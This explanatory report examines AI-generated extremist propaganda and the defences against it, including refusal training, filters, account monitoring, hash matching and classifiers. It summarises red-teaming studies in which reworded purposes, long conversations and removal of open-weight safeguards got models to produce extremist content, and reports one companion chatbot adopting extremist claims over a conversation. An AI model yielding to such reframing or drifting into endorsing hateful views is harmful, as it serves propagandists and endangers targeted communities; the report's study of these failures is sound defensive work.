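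Only a small fraction of sympathisers turn violent. If one in 10,000 went on to attack someone, even 1,800 new sympathisers per campaign would mean roughly one attack for every five and a half campaigns. Any one campaign would most likely lead to no attack, but a single attack can kill dozens of people. This partly explains why the same evidence can leave one side calm and the other worried.

### Harms that need no converts

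Some extremist material harms people without persuading anyone. If someone sends 500 threatening messages with AI-made pictures of a burning mosque to its few hundred worshippers, the messages convert no one, but some of the worshippers may stay at home. Under the model above, this would have no effect. Baele lists harassment campaigns among the uses that generative AI makes easier, along with blackmail using compromising deepfakes and floods of posts that make an opponent's forum unusable. Here volume matters in itself, because each extra message reaches someone who did not choose to see it and can't easily ignore it.

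Less is known about how often extremists have used AI this way, and with what result. During the Gaza war, pro-Hamas propagandists circulated fake pictures of Israeli soldiers wearing nappies. Cosgrove and colleagues say such material is meant to inflame emotions and undermine the enemy's morale. Its effect on the soldiers is unknown, though pictures like these also entertain supporters.

Normalisation is a slower harm, in which people come to see hateful opinions as common or acceptable without necessarily adopting them. Costello's participants were reluctant to share conspiracy theories they had come to find more believable, perhaps because false posts can damage a person's reputation. That reluctance might weaken if feeds and comment sections made such opinions look ordinary. The existing experiments cannot detect this effect because they are built around one sitting, and it would take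 many exposures over a long time.

Mobilisation after a triggering event happens within hours. A false rumour about the attacker, or a poster with a time and place, can be enough to draw someone already angry about a stabbing into a riot, even if their ideology hasn't changed. The rapid fading of persuasive effects, which reassures sceptics, doesn't matter here because the belief only has to last until the next evening. Speed of production matters more than quality, and AI-made images appeared soon after the Southport attack. Evidence about how much such images contribute is still weak, because the people who share them might have gone out anyway, and nobody knows how large the crowds would have been without them.

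## Can AI developers stop their models from producing it?

Developers can block much of the openly extremist material that people request from their services. They catch much less of the coded or humorous material, and they lose most of their control once they publish a model for anyone to download. Their safeguards are filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and answers with separate software, and monitoring how people use their accounts over time.

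### Filtering the training data

A model trained on less extremist writing should learn less of its jargon and fewer of its arguments, but that writing is hard to find among billions of documents. *Beyond the pale*, which estimated that at least one document in 2,000 was extremist, shows how unreliable the search can be. Dmitry Nikolaev and Ashley Mattheis took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion word fragments of English text. They gave four language models three definitions of extremism and asked each to pick out matching documents. A fifth model rechecked the results. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 documents that had passed both checks.

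Only ten of the 30 were extremist. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Six more expressed hatred of a group without an extremist narrative. Four were news reports about extremism or terrorism, and four were political discussions from outside Europe and North America that Mattheis could not judge without local knowledge. A developer who deleted everything the software flagged would delete journalism along with the propaganda. None of the 30 contained jihadist propaganda, perhaps because platforms had removed much of it before anyone collected the text.

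Even if developers filtered neo-Nazi forums out of its training data, a model could still imitate one after being shown a few posts. It might also be worse at recognising extremist slang when a user tried to slip it in. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should delete extremist texts or keep them with an explanation of what they are.

### Training the model to refuse

After the initial training, developers train a model further on examples of good behaviour. People, or another model, compare several answers to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the preferred response to a request for a racist leaflet is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and others like it. Because this is a tendency rather than a fixed rule, the model's response can change with the wording of the request.

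For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases and gave a warning followed by the content in 15 per cent. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, the share that models answered rose from 17 to 42 per cent. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but a much smaller share on less notorious subjects. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, concludes that developers prepared for the questions they expected. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, and the results it has reported concern help with attacks, not propaganda.

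Propaganda is probably harder to refuse consistently than bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. A speech in the voice of a fascist leader could be for a school play, a novel or a rally, and the model has only the request and whatever the user says about it to go on.

### Testing refusal on its own

Researchers who download an open-weight model and run it themselves do so without the developer's filters or account checks, so their tests show how much protection the model's training provides on its own.

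Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, tested six small open-weight models with 3,840 prompts that combined types of post, subjects, speakers and four purposes (propaganda, recruitment, tactical instruction and attack planning). The share of prompts that produced extremist content ranged from 3 per cent for Meta's Llama 3 to 97 per cent for one of Google's Gemma models. It was 58 per cent for Llama 2, Meta's previous generation, so a developer can greatly reduce this share from one release to the next.

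The study also graded answers from 0 (a refusal) to 4 (help with recruitment or attacks). Level 2 covers passive sympathy for extremist views, which the researchers thought might count as legitimate dissent. Many answers from the worst models were at level 2 or level 3 (explicit propaganda), so the 97 per cent includes some speech that the researchers would hesitate to suppress.

They then tried two added defences on the five models other than Llama 3. Further training on safe answers lowered the rate of extremist content in two models but raised it in three, including from 58 to 95 per cent in Llama 2. Further training can weaken a model's existing refusals even when it is meant to strengthen them. Adding safety instructions to each request worked better, lowering the rate in four of the five models.

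These figures are rough. The researchers used Llama 3, the model with the best score, to detect extremist answers, and all six models are now old. The prompts came partly from templates, which real users would not follow.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models for *The Safety Divide*, a study published in December 2025. Researchers sent each model ten prompts, ten times each, for a total of 1,700 responses. They combined the rates of refusal, evasion and harmful content into a score out of 100 for each model. "Evasion" included answers that opened with a disclaimer and then complied. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 and Google's Gemma-3 scored 57. The models produced harmful content in 14 per cent of responses to a request for Holocaust denial, and no model refused a request based on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory.

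ADL's scores partly measure how readily a model refuses, which is different from how safe it is. Software identified refusals by looking for stock phrases and harmful content by looking for keywords, including "racist", which a good rebuttal might also contain. People reviewed some of the results. An open model from OpenAI scored 99 by refusing almost everything, so ADL left it out of most comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75 and the older GPT-4o scored 94, partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give careful partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused.

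The Jewish news agency JTA pointed out in *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) that ADL's prompts were long and elaborate, although ADL said the models were "easily" manipulated. The objection is fair for casual users, but a committed propagandist would be willing to write a long prompt.

### Filters around the model

A company can also run separate classifiers on its own service to check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can update these classifiers without retraining the model. The classifiers can also examine a finished picture or video, whatever the user said to get it. They sometimes block harmless material and miss harmful material. An outside tester usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier.

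ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* describes 50 hateful or extremist requests that analysts sent to four video generators between August and October 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's model refused two, and the older Sora 1 refused none. Sora 2 refused several requests that ADL had earlier reported to OpenAI. OpenAI may have improved its protections generally, or it may have dealt only with those examples.

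Obscure references caused the most widespread failures. All four generators made cartoons that alluded to mass killers or violent online networks in ways most people would miss. A filter can catch such a reference only if someone at the company has heard of it, and extremist communities keep inventing new ones. ADL recommends that companies hire specialists who follow extremist vocabulary.

Some coded jokes would get past even a well-informed filter. A picture of laundry for the "race-mixing" joke would look harmless, because its meaning depends on who posts it and who sees it. A filter strict enough to block it would also block detergent advertisements. Users can also generate a picture of a smiling blond family, then add a hateful caption about migrants in an ordinary editing program, where the AI company cannot see it.

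Ordinary users can receive hateful material without trying to trick a model. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats imitating average users, held between August and October 2025. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, scored highest, with 80 out of 100 for recognising and countering hateful ideas. The other five models scored between 21 and 57, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The models tended to do worst on extremist narratives. By type of task, they did worst at summarising documents, where some supplied arguments for a hateful theory without saying anything was wrong with it.

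### Ten chatbots in long conversations

For their ISD study *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested how ten chatbots behaved in conversations of up to ten prompts. Two analysts separately posed as users with antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas at three stages, from curiosity through settled belief to wanting to act. The analysts rated each of the roughly 1,800 responses, 180 per chatbot, for risk on a scale of 1 to 5.

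The chatbot of a fringe social network that far-right extremists use gave high-risk answers, rated 4 or 5, in 162 of its 180 responses. The other nine chatbots, all mainstream, gave 54, or one in 30 of their answers. Three of these were companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. They gave 33 of the 54, about one in 16 of their answers, compared with one in 51 for the six general-purpose chatbots.

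ISD describes the fringe chatbot as a product designed to reinforce a particular world view. Safeguards therefore depend on the developer wanting them. If a mainstream company refuses a request, the user can turn to a service whose owner shares their opinions.

Among the mainstream systems, the average risk rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. One companion app rejected extremist claims at first but had adopted them by the end of the conversation. The researchers had expected firmer resistance as the simulated user moved closer to acting, but average risk hardly changed between stages. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation down.

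The high-risk answers mostly endorsed conspiracy theories and seldom urged violence directly. The test also covered only how chatbots respond to a troubled user, and they might respond differently to a request for fifty leaflets. Still, the drift toward riskier answers over ten prompts suggests that single-question tests, like Tech Against Terrorism's, make safeguards look stronger than they are in ordinary use.

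### Watching accounts

AI developers can monitor accounts for patterns that no single request reveals. A request to translate a religious text is harmless, and so is a request for a dramatic picture of a horseman. But an account that makes both requests every day, in eight languages and with the same logo, may belong to a propaganda outlet. The developer can then ban the account, look for others that behave the same way, and warn other companies or the police.

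OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for political propaganda. They had it write social media posts for invented people, produce code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and polish their work reports. A marketing firm might make similar requests, but OpenAI learned a good deal about the operation from seeing them together. An extremist outlet that used a chatbot for all its office work would expose itself in the same way.

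Bans are common, but companies rarely say how many concern extremism. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That total covers every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries, with no separate figure for extremists. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

The companies' case studies contain little more about extremists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its categories are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Extremism is not a separate category, although a propaganda campaign could count as an influence operation. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse"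 but the most notable and novel ones it found, so a teenager's cartoon of a mass killer would probably not be included.

A company also cannot report misuse it did not notice, and it may see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models for different parts of their work. Outsiders have little information with which to check companies' reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on tests of responsible behaviour, and that they became less transparent in 2025.

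Tech Against Terrorism keeps the best independent tally, with more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools. The tally excludes propaganda, and Hadley warns that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

### What happens when anyone can download the model

A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up the layers that depend on its own computers.

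| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | Affects every user | Remains, but the user can train the model further on extremist texts |
| Trained refusal | Works unevenly | Remains until someone removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | None, unless the user installs some |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can see and close accounts | None |

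Once someone has downloaded a model, its trained refusal is the main remaining obstacle, and it is a weak one because the user can alter the model's parameters. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Other people have published copies altered to remove refusals, and the two that Tech Against Terrorism included in its benchmark complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Altered models sometimes perform worse than the originals, but nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

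The largest open-weight models need equipment that few individuals own, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can see what their customers do. Hadley wants these companies, and the sites that distribute models, to share responsibility for checking who runs altered versions on a large scale.

Hadley still supports publishing open models. They are cheap, they keep private data on the user's own computers, and they let countries that will never build a leading AI company run capable systems under their own laws. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers who defeated the 21 models' safeguards, calls open models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, and says the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Closed models are not always safer, since Falcon3, an open-weight model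 from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude, a closed model, as the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark.

The case against open release is that developers cannot correct a mistake afterward, whereas they can change or withdraw a closed model. Hadley therefore proposes that developers try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test. If a very capable model's safeguards were easy to remove, he thinks the right response might be to restrict its release or not release it.

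Withholding future models makes more sense as a safeguard against weapons than against propaganda. A stronger model might give an attacker knowledge that no earlier one could. For written propaganda, the models people have already downloaded are probably good enough, since even a small one fooled readers in the study by Loth and colleagues. Withholding new ones would not remove those copies, though it might delay improvements in video.

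### Where propaganda ranks among AI risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for assessing and limiting the gravest dangers from their models. Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap* that none of the three treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists, but as people who might misuse chemical, biological or similar weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among its main risks without naming terrorist use.

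The companies' usage policies do forbid extremism, and OpenAI and Anthropic have included it in the safety testing of recent models, though Heath notes that neither defines the term there. He wants them to give the subject higher priority, with regular tests by specialists, a shared system for reporting misuse, and permanent staff in government AI institutes. Hadley adds that funders of AI safety spend heavily on unlikely catastrophes while people already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. Both men know the field well and have a professional interest in more testing, since Heath works as an outside tester for OpenAI and Anthropic and Hadley's organisation offers developers its help.

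There are good reasons to rank propaganda lower. The frameworks exist for events that could kill or harm enormous numbers of people, and nobody has shown that AI-made propaganda has caused any additional attack. They are also most useful for abilities that models do not yet have, because companies still have time to prepare, but models have been able to write plausible propaganda since 2020.

Extremists have also gained less from AI than cybercriminals have. An article from GNET (2026), GIFCT's academic network, describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records.

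Much of the evidence critics cite is about help with attacks, such as advice on explosives or targets. This evidence supports testing models for that kind of help more strongly than creating a separate category for propaganda.

Developers should test for propaganda even if it ranks low. Abishethvarman and colleagues ran all six of their models on a single graphics card, and a company could run a similar test without delaying a release. The test should cover languages besides English, the only language in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, because translation is one of the tasks that generative tools have made easiest for extremists.

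## Can platforms block copies of material they already know?

Platforms can block most copies of a known extremist file, even resized or compressed ones. Their software compares each upload with a list of short digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known files. This technique, called hash matching, cannot block a newly generated picture until a moderator has added its hash to the list.

### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

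A hash is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that software calculates from a file. Companies can share hashes without sharing the material itself, because it is very hard to rebuild a picture from its hash.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies one exact file. If someone changes a single pixel, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Tom Thorley, then director of technology at the industry forum GIFCT, explains in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) that such hashes are fast to compute and hardly ever match the wrong file, but miss every altered copy. Altered copies are common even when nobody is trying to avoid detection, because many apps compress pictures and people share screenshots.

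A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. A simple version divides the picture into 16 squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each darker one. Suppose a poster has the hash 1011 0010 1100 0111 and a smaller copy has 1011 0010 1100 0101. The two hashes differ only in the fifteenth bit. The platform chooses a threshold, the largest number of differing bits it will treat as a match.

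Suppose two more pictures arrive. One is the same poster with a caption across the bottom, and its hash, 1011 0010 1100 1001, differs from the original in three bits. The other is an unrelated beach photograph, and its hash, 1001 0110 1010 0110, differs in five. The last column below shows how often a random hash would match the poster's.

| Threshold | Resized copy (1 bit differs) | Captioned copy (3 bits) | Beach photograph (5 bits) | Chance of a random match |
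| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Missed | Missed | Not matched | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1 | Caught | Missed | Not matched | 1 in 3,855 |
| 3 | Caught | Caught | Not matched | 1 in 94 |
| 5 | Caught | Caught | Wrongly matched | About 1 in 10 |

A higher threshold improves recall, the share of copies the platform catches, but lowers precision, the share of matches that are copies.

Real hashes are longer, which makes chance matches much rarer. PDQ, a picture-hashing method from Meta, produces 256 bits. Two random strings of that length differ in about 128 places on average. They differ in fewer than 80 only about once in 2.3 billion comparisons. But a platform that checked a million uploads a day against 330,000 known pictures would make 330 billion comparisons, so a threshold of 79 would still give it about 140 false matches a day. Different pictures can also get similar hashes because they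 share a layout, as two pages of black text on white paper do. Platforms therefore need a much stricter threshold, so they miss some heavily edited copies. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, a 2024 survey, lists cropping and editing among the changes that perceptual hashes still need to withstand better.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), by Facebook vice-president Guy Rosen, gave the company's account of what happened to the video. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, but by then at least one viewer had saved a copy, and someone had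 posted a link to it on the message board 8chan.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed roughly 300,000 more after they had appeared. Matching therefore stopped about 80 per cent of the copies Facebook found, and a smaller share of all copies if Facebook missed some. Rosen did not say how many people saw the 300,000.

Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some uploaders worked together and kept editing it to defeat the matching software. Many others made matching harder without meaning to, for example by filming a television with a phone or recording their computer screen. Websites that wanted visitors also cut and re-recorded the footage. Facebook responded partly with an experimental tool that matched the soundtrack, which was often still recognizable when the picture had changed too much to match.

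Facebook had simplified the task by banning every copy, including extracts in news reports and posts that condemned the killings, so a match was enough to justify removal. With most terrorist footage, a moderator still has to work out who is showing it and why, because a hash doesn't contain that information.

Rosen contrasted the video with Islamic State's official propaganda, which Facebook's matching had handled well. That propaganda went to a small core of followers, and neither broadcasters nor ordinary users copied it on a large scale.

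### The shared lists

A file that one platform has blocked can reappear on another within minutes, so companies share their hashes. GIFCT, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the largest shared hash database for terrorist material. It had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). TikTok, where ISD found most of the jihadist AI videos it identified, joined only in 2025, as did Snap, Roblox and Anthropic (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

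GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024. They represented some 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 pictures, 78,000 videos and about 200 PDFs. One item can have many hashes, because the database uses several hashing methods and people circulate altered versions. Based on GIFCT's percentages, roughly 90,000 of the hashes are of material from the Christchurch attacker.

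The database is most useful in the hours after an attack. After a violent extremist attack in Kuching, Malaysia, in October 2026, members added about 826 visually distinct items in 31 hours, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). GIFCT ended the alert partly because of members' reports about attempts to upload new versions.

Member companies decide what to add to the database, within GIFCT's published criteria. The criteria first covered only pictures and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list of al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates. GIFCT extended them in 2019 to attackers' recordings of their own violence, and later to manifestos and links to listed material. It says these extensions help address a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism generally.

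The criteria consider who produced an item as well as what it shows. Much AI-made material comes from fans and trolls with no group behind them, so a cartoon that celebrates a bomber may not qualify, although any company can add it to its own list. Each member reviews a matching post under its own rules and decides whether to remove it.

Outsiders can check very little of the GIFCT hash database. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use it, and GIFCT stores no copies of the original files, so a reviewer needs a company's copy of a file to see what its hash represents. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 only about 2 per cent of hashes had any such feedback. Nearly all of it was positive, but this is weak evidence about the other 98 per cent. Members must have a way to handle appeals, so users can contest a removal but cannot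 inspect the entry that caused it.

START, an American university research centre on terrorism, led an outside review of the database's inclusion criteria in 2024. The review recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT (2025) promised to adopt them that year.

Tech Against Terrorism maintains a separate hash list for platforms. Its archive of verified terrorist and violent extremist material contains 53,990 files, from which it has produced 213,512 hashes, about four per file. The organisation decides what to include using human reviewers and automated classification. Because it keeps the files, it can recheck old decisions more easily than is possible in GIFCT's system, where a company may have deleted the original. Platforms that use the list still have to trust the organisation's judgment about material they have not seen.

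Both lists are small compared with those for child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 514,831 abuse pictures and videos in 2025 alone, according to its *All-time hash data*, and a person graded each one. GIFCT's entire database held fewer distinct items a year earlier. Tech Against Terrorism explains that child-protection bodies have had decades of legal backing and investment, while terrorist groups publish irregularly and through controlled channels.

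Platforms also cannot catch some copies by matching them against a list of known material. When a post contains only a link to a file stored elsewhere, the platform has no picture to match. A report that GIFCT produced with Britain's Home Office found that extremist material remained available on file-sharing services despite hash matching, and that links to it were very hard to monitor. Thorley wrote in 2023 that audio was another gap. GIFCT has since planned a working group in which member companies will discuss audio analysis and the sharing of links.

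Matching is harder on encrypted messaging services because the company cannot read the messages, so the software would have to examine pictures on the user's phone. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* describes fears that such software could have hidden functions and become a tool for mass surveillance. Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods that protect privacy, but these still need too much computing power for practical use.

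### Why new items get through, and why matching still helps

A perceptual hash records a picture's appearance but not its message. If someone asks a generative model for a hundred posters on one hateful theme, each will have its own arrangement of light and dark, and matching software will treat them as unrelated pictures. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* warns that extremists could also use the tools to remake old propaganda so that it no longer matches the original's hash. Supporters of Islamic State have turned some of its videos into cartoons, which may already avoid matching in this way, though a cartoon that keeps the original chant could still be matched by its audio.

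Matching therefore cannot begin for each new item until a user reports it, a moderator finds it, or a classifier that looks for unseen extremist material detects it. If the item spreads quickly, most of its audience may have seen it by then.

Matching is still worthwhile because a few items attract most of the views, and people repost those. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone publishes 1,000 generated clips, of which 990 get 100 views each and ten get 50,000 each. Fans then repost each of the ten popular clips 20 times, and every repost gets 5,000 views. The reposts account for a million of the roughly 1.6 million total views. A platform that identified the ten clips before the reposting began could prevent up to a million views by adding only those ten to its list. It would prevent fewer if fans altered the clips or moderators noticed them late.

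Generative tools weaken this defence in one respect, because a fan who cannot repost a blocked clip can make another on the same theme that won't match any known material. However, the new clip has to win its own audience. A new joke about a dancing bomber can easily replace a blocked one, but a synthetic scene does not replace genuine footage of an attack or a real statement from a group's leader. Matching is therefore most effective against authentic recordings and least effective against AI slop.

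### Matching by meaning

A system that compared items by meaning could in principle catch a redrawn poster or a translated leaflet. Tech Against Terrorism has proposed investigating how well generative models can detect terrorist content from its meaning, but it gave no test results.

One way to detect copies is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds, that a model produces to represent a picture or a text. Developers train the model to give similar lists to items with similar content. Software can then measure how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no similarity.

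As a simplified example, suppose the software represents a known extremist poster as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a redrawn version with the same message as (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). To compare them, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, which gives 0.94. It then divides by the vector lengths of the two lists, 0.99 and 0.96, to get a similarity of about 0.98. A gardening leaflet at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.28 against the original poster. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would flag the redrawn poster, which a perceptual hash would probably miss, and would not flag the leaflet.

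Matching by meaning can also flag a news article about the poster, because the two share most of their content. If the article's list were (0.85, 0.15, 0.45), it would score more than 0.99, higher than the redrawn poster, so no threshold could catch the redrawn poster without also catching the article. Satire and posts that argue against the message may cause the same problem. A perceptual hash also matches a news report that reproduces the original picture, but matching by meaning would extend such errors to reports that only describe it.

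Matching by meaning could still help find items for moderators to review. Moderators could add a new example to the list without retraining the model, and they could see which known item triggered each match, which would make mistakes easier to spot. A fair test would include journalism, satire and religious writing alongside the propaganda, and count how many extra extremist items the system found for each extra harmless post it flagged.

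## Can automated classifiers recognise new extremist material?

Classifiers can recognise much of the extremist material that no moderator has seen before, especially when it is explicit and in English. They do worse with coded language, humour and unfamiliar movements. Extremist posts are also so rare that most of the posts flagged by even an accurate classifier are harmless.

### How software judges a new post

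A classifier is a model that assigns content to a category, such as extremist or not. To train one, developers collect thousands of posts and pay people to label each one. Most text classifiers start from a model that has already learned the general patterns of a language. The model turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an added layer converts that into a score between 0 and 1. Training then brings the scores closer to the human labels. The trained classifier gives high scores to posts that resemble the labelled extremist ones, including posts written after training ended.

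The platform then decides how to act on each score. It might remove posts that score above 0.98, send those between 0.7 and 0.98 to a moderator, and leave the rest up. Lowering these thresholds catches more extremist posts but also more harmless ones.

A classifier trained on Islamic State's magazines may give an incel's post a low score because the vocabulary is different. If the platform changes its rules, people usually have to label a new set of examples.

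A large language model avoids that delay. The platform gives it the written policy and the post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy and why. The platform can change the rules by editing that policy. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even small changes in a policy's wording can alter the decision on an unchanged post. It proposes storing past decisions as precedents instead. Each precedent similar enough to a new post counts as one vote for its label, and moderators change the policy by relabelling precedents. This resembles matching by meaning, so it should also have trouble telling a poster from a news article about it.

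### Why most flags are wrong

Recall is the share of extremist posts that a classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly extremist. Researchers often combine them into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either recall or precision is low.

Suppose a platform receives a billion posts in a day, and one in 100,000 is extremist. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the extremist posts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

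| | Extremist posts | Harmless posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts received | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 998,990,010 |

The classifier flags about 1,009,500 posts, of which 9,500 are extremist. Its precision is therefore 0.94 per cent, and its F1 is about 0.02. Both figures are low because extremist posts are rare. If half of all posts were extremist, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9 per cent.

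The platform cannot safely remove everything the classifier flags, because it would delete about 105 harmless posts for every extremist one. If moderators spent 30 seconds checking each flag, the platform would need about 1,050 of them working eight-hour shifts every day. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

A second check can reduce the number of posts people have to review. Suppose a language model checks the million flagged posts again, keeps 90 per cent of the extremist ones and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves 8,550 extremist posts and about 10,000 harmless ones, which about 20 people could review in a day. The platform would miss 1,450 extremist posts instead of 500.

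This arithmetic assumes that the second model can clear the posts that the first wrongly flagged. In practice, both may wrongly flag the same post, such as a news report that quotes a manifesto. *Beyond the pale* used two models to search for extremist documents in AI training data. Using the British government's definition of extremism, one model picked out 195 of 200,000 documents, and a second confirmed 150. An expert then read ten of the confirmed documents and found five extremist. With Berger's definition, the models agreed on 176 documents, but only two of the ten that the expert read were extremist. Samples of ten are too small for a reliable error rate, but they show that agreement between two models is weak evidence that a document is extremist.

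The choice of model mattered as much as the definition. With Berger's definition, the least consistent model in *Beyond the pale* flagged 1,356 documents, more than four times as many as the most cautious model. Nikolaev and Mattheis could not estimate how many extremist documents every model missed, because checking the discarded documents would have taken too long. Platforms have the same difficulty, so they usually know their precision much better than their recall.

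### Tests on text written by AI

Most detectors were trained on posts written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also work on AI-written hate speech, using texts that six language models wrote about 34 groups defined by traits such as religion, race or disability. After people labelled the texts, 7,838 were usable, 3,641 of them hateful. The best of eight detectors had an F1 of 0.864, averaged over the hateful and harmless categories.

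The detectors' scores varied greatly with the model that wrote the text. Google's Perspective, a widely used detector, scored 0.878 on texts by GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on texts by the newer GPT-4. One reason was that the detectors often misclassified profanity as hatred, and about 53 per cent of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and compared the results with scores on human-written posts. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors.

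| Detector | Text by GPT-3.5 | Text by GPT-4 | Posts by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TweetHate, an open-source detector | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The human posts came from a different dataset with its own labels, which may explain part of the drop. But the results give no reason to think that AI-written hate speech is harder to detect than human-written hate speech. They suggest that a test using only AI-written text can make a detector look better than it is. The replication could not test how well detectors handle hate speech from the newest OpenAI models it included, because those models did not write any.

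Both studies concern hate speech, which only partly overlaps with extremism. Tests on AI-written extremist text are fewer and less encouraging. Abishethvarman and colleagues tested whether open-weight models would produce extremist content, and also had Llama 3 sort the output into four types, which included recruitment and attack planning. Llama 3 chose the right type for between 28 and 51 per cent of texts, depending on which model had written them, while random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. Sorting extremist texts by type is harder than telling them from harmless ones, but a platform may need to do it because a recruitment post and an attack plan call for different responses.

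Some developers train classifiers on AI-written text because real examples are scarce. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for toxic messages in online games whose training data included only 24 examples of extremism. Its developers added 100 that a language model had helped to write. The classifier may therefore learn to recognise the style of the language model's text instead of that of extremists. A fair test would use only messages that people wrote.

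### Coded language, images and other languages

Classifiers have trouble recognising extremist slang that they were not trained on. *IYKYK* tested whether seven language models could identify the private vocabulary of an incel forum and a white supremacist forum. The best F1 was 0.80 for the incel forum and 0.64 for the white supremacist one. Incels build many of their words from the same few parts, so these words are easy to spot. Without them, the incel score fell to 0.71.

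Models were much better at explaining a word when they were given examples of its use. A model that received only the word and a general description of in-group language correctly defined 45 per cent of the incel terms. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90 per cent of the incel terms but only about 74 per cent of the white supremacist ones, because that movement uses many acronyms and symbols that cannot be understood from context. The model rewrote one post that alluded to suicide and mass murder as a remark about romance and emotional distress. The researchers used models from 2024, and today's should do better, but new slang will keep appearing after any model's training ends.

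Further training on extremist forums also helps ordinary classifiers. *IYKYK* trained one further on about 18 million posts from the two forums, then tested how well it rated the degree of radicalisation in other posts. The best F1 in English rose from 0.57 to 0.62. The test posts were mainly jihadist and alt-right, so training on two movements helped somewhat with others. The gains were smaller in French, probably because most of the forum posts were in English.

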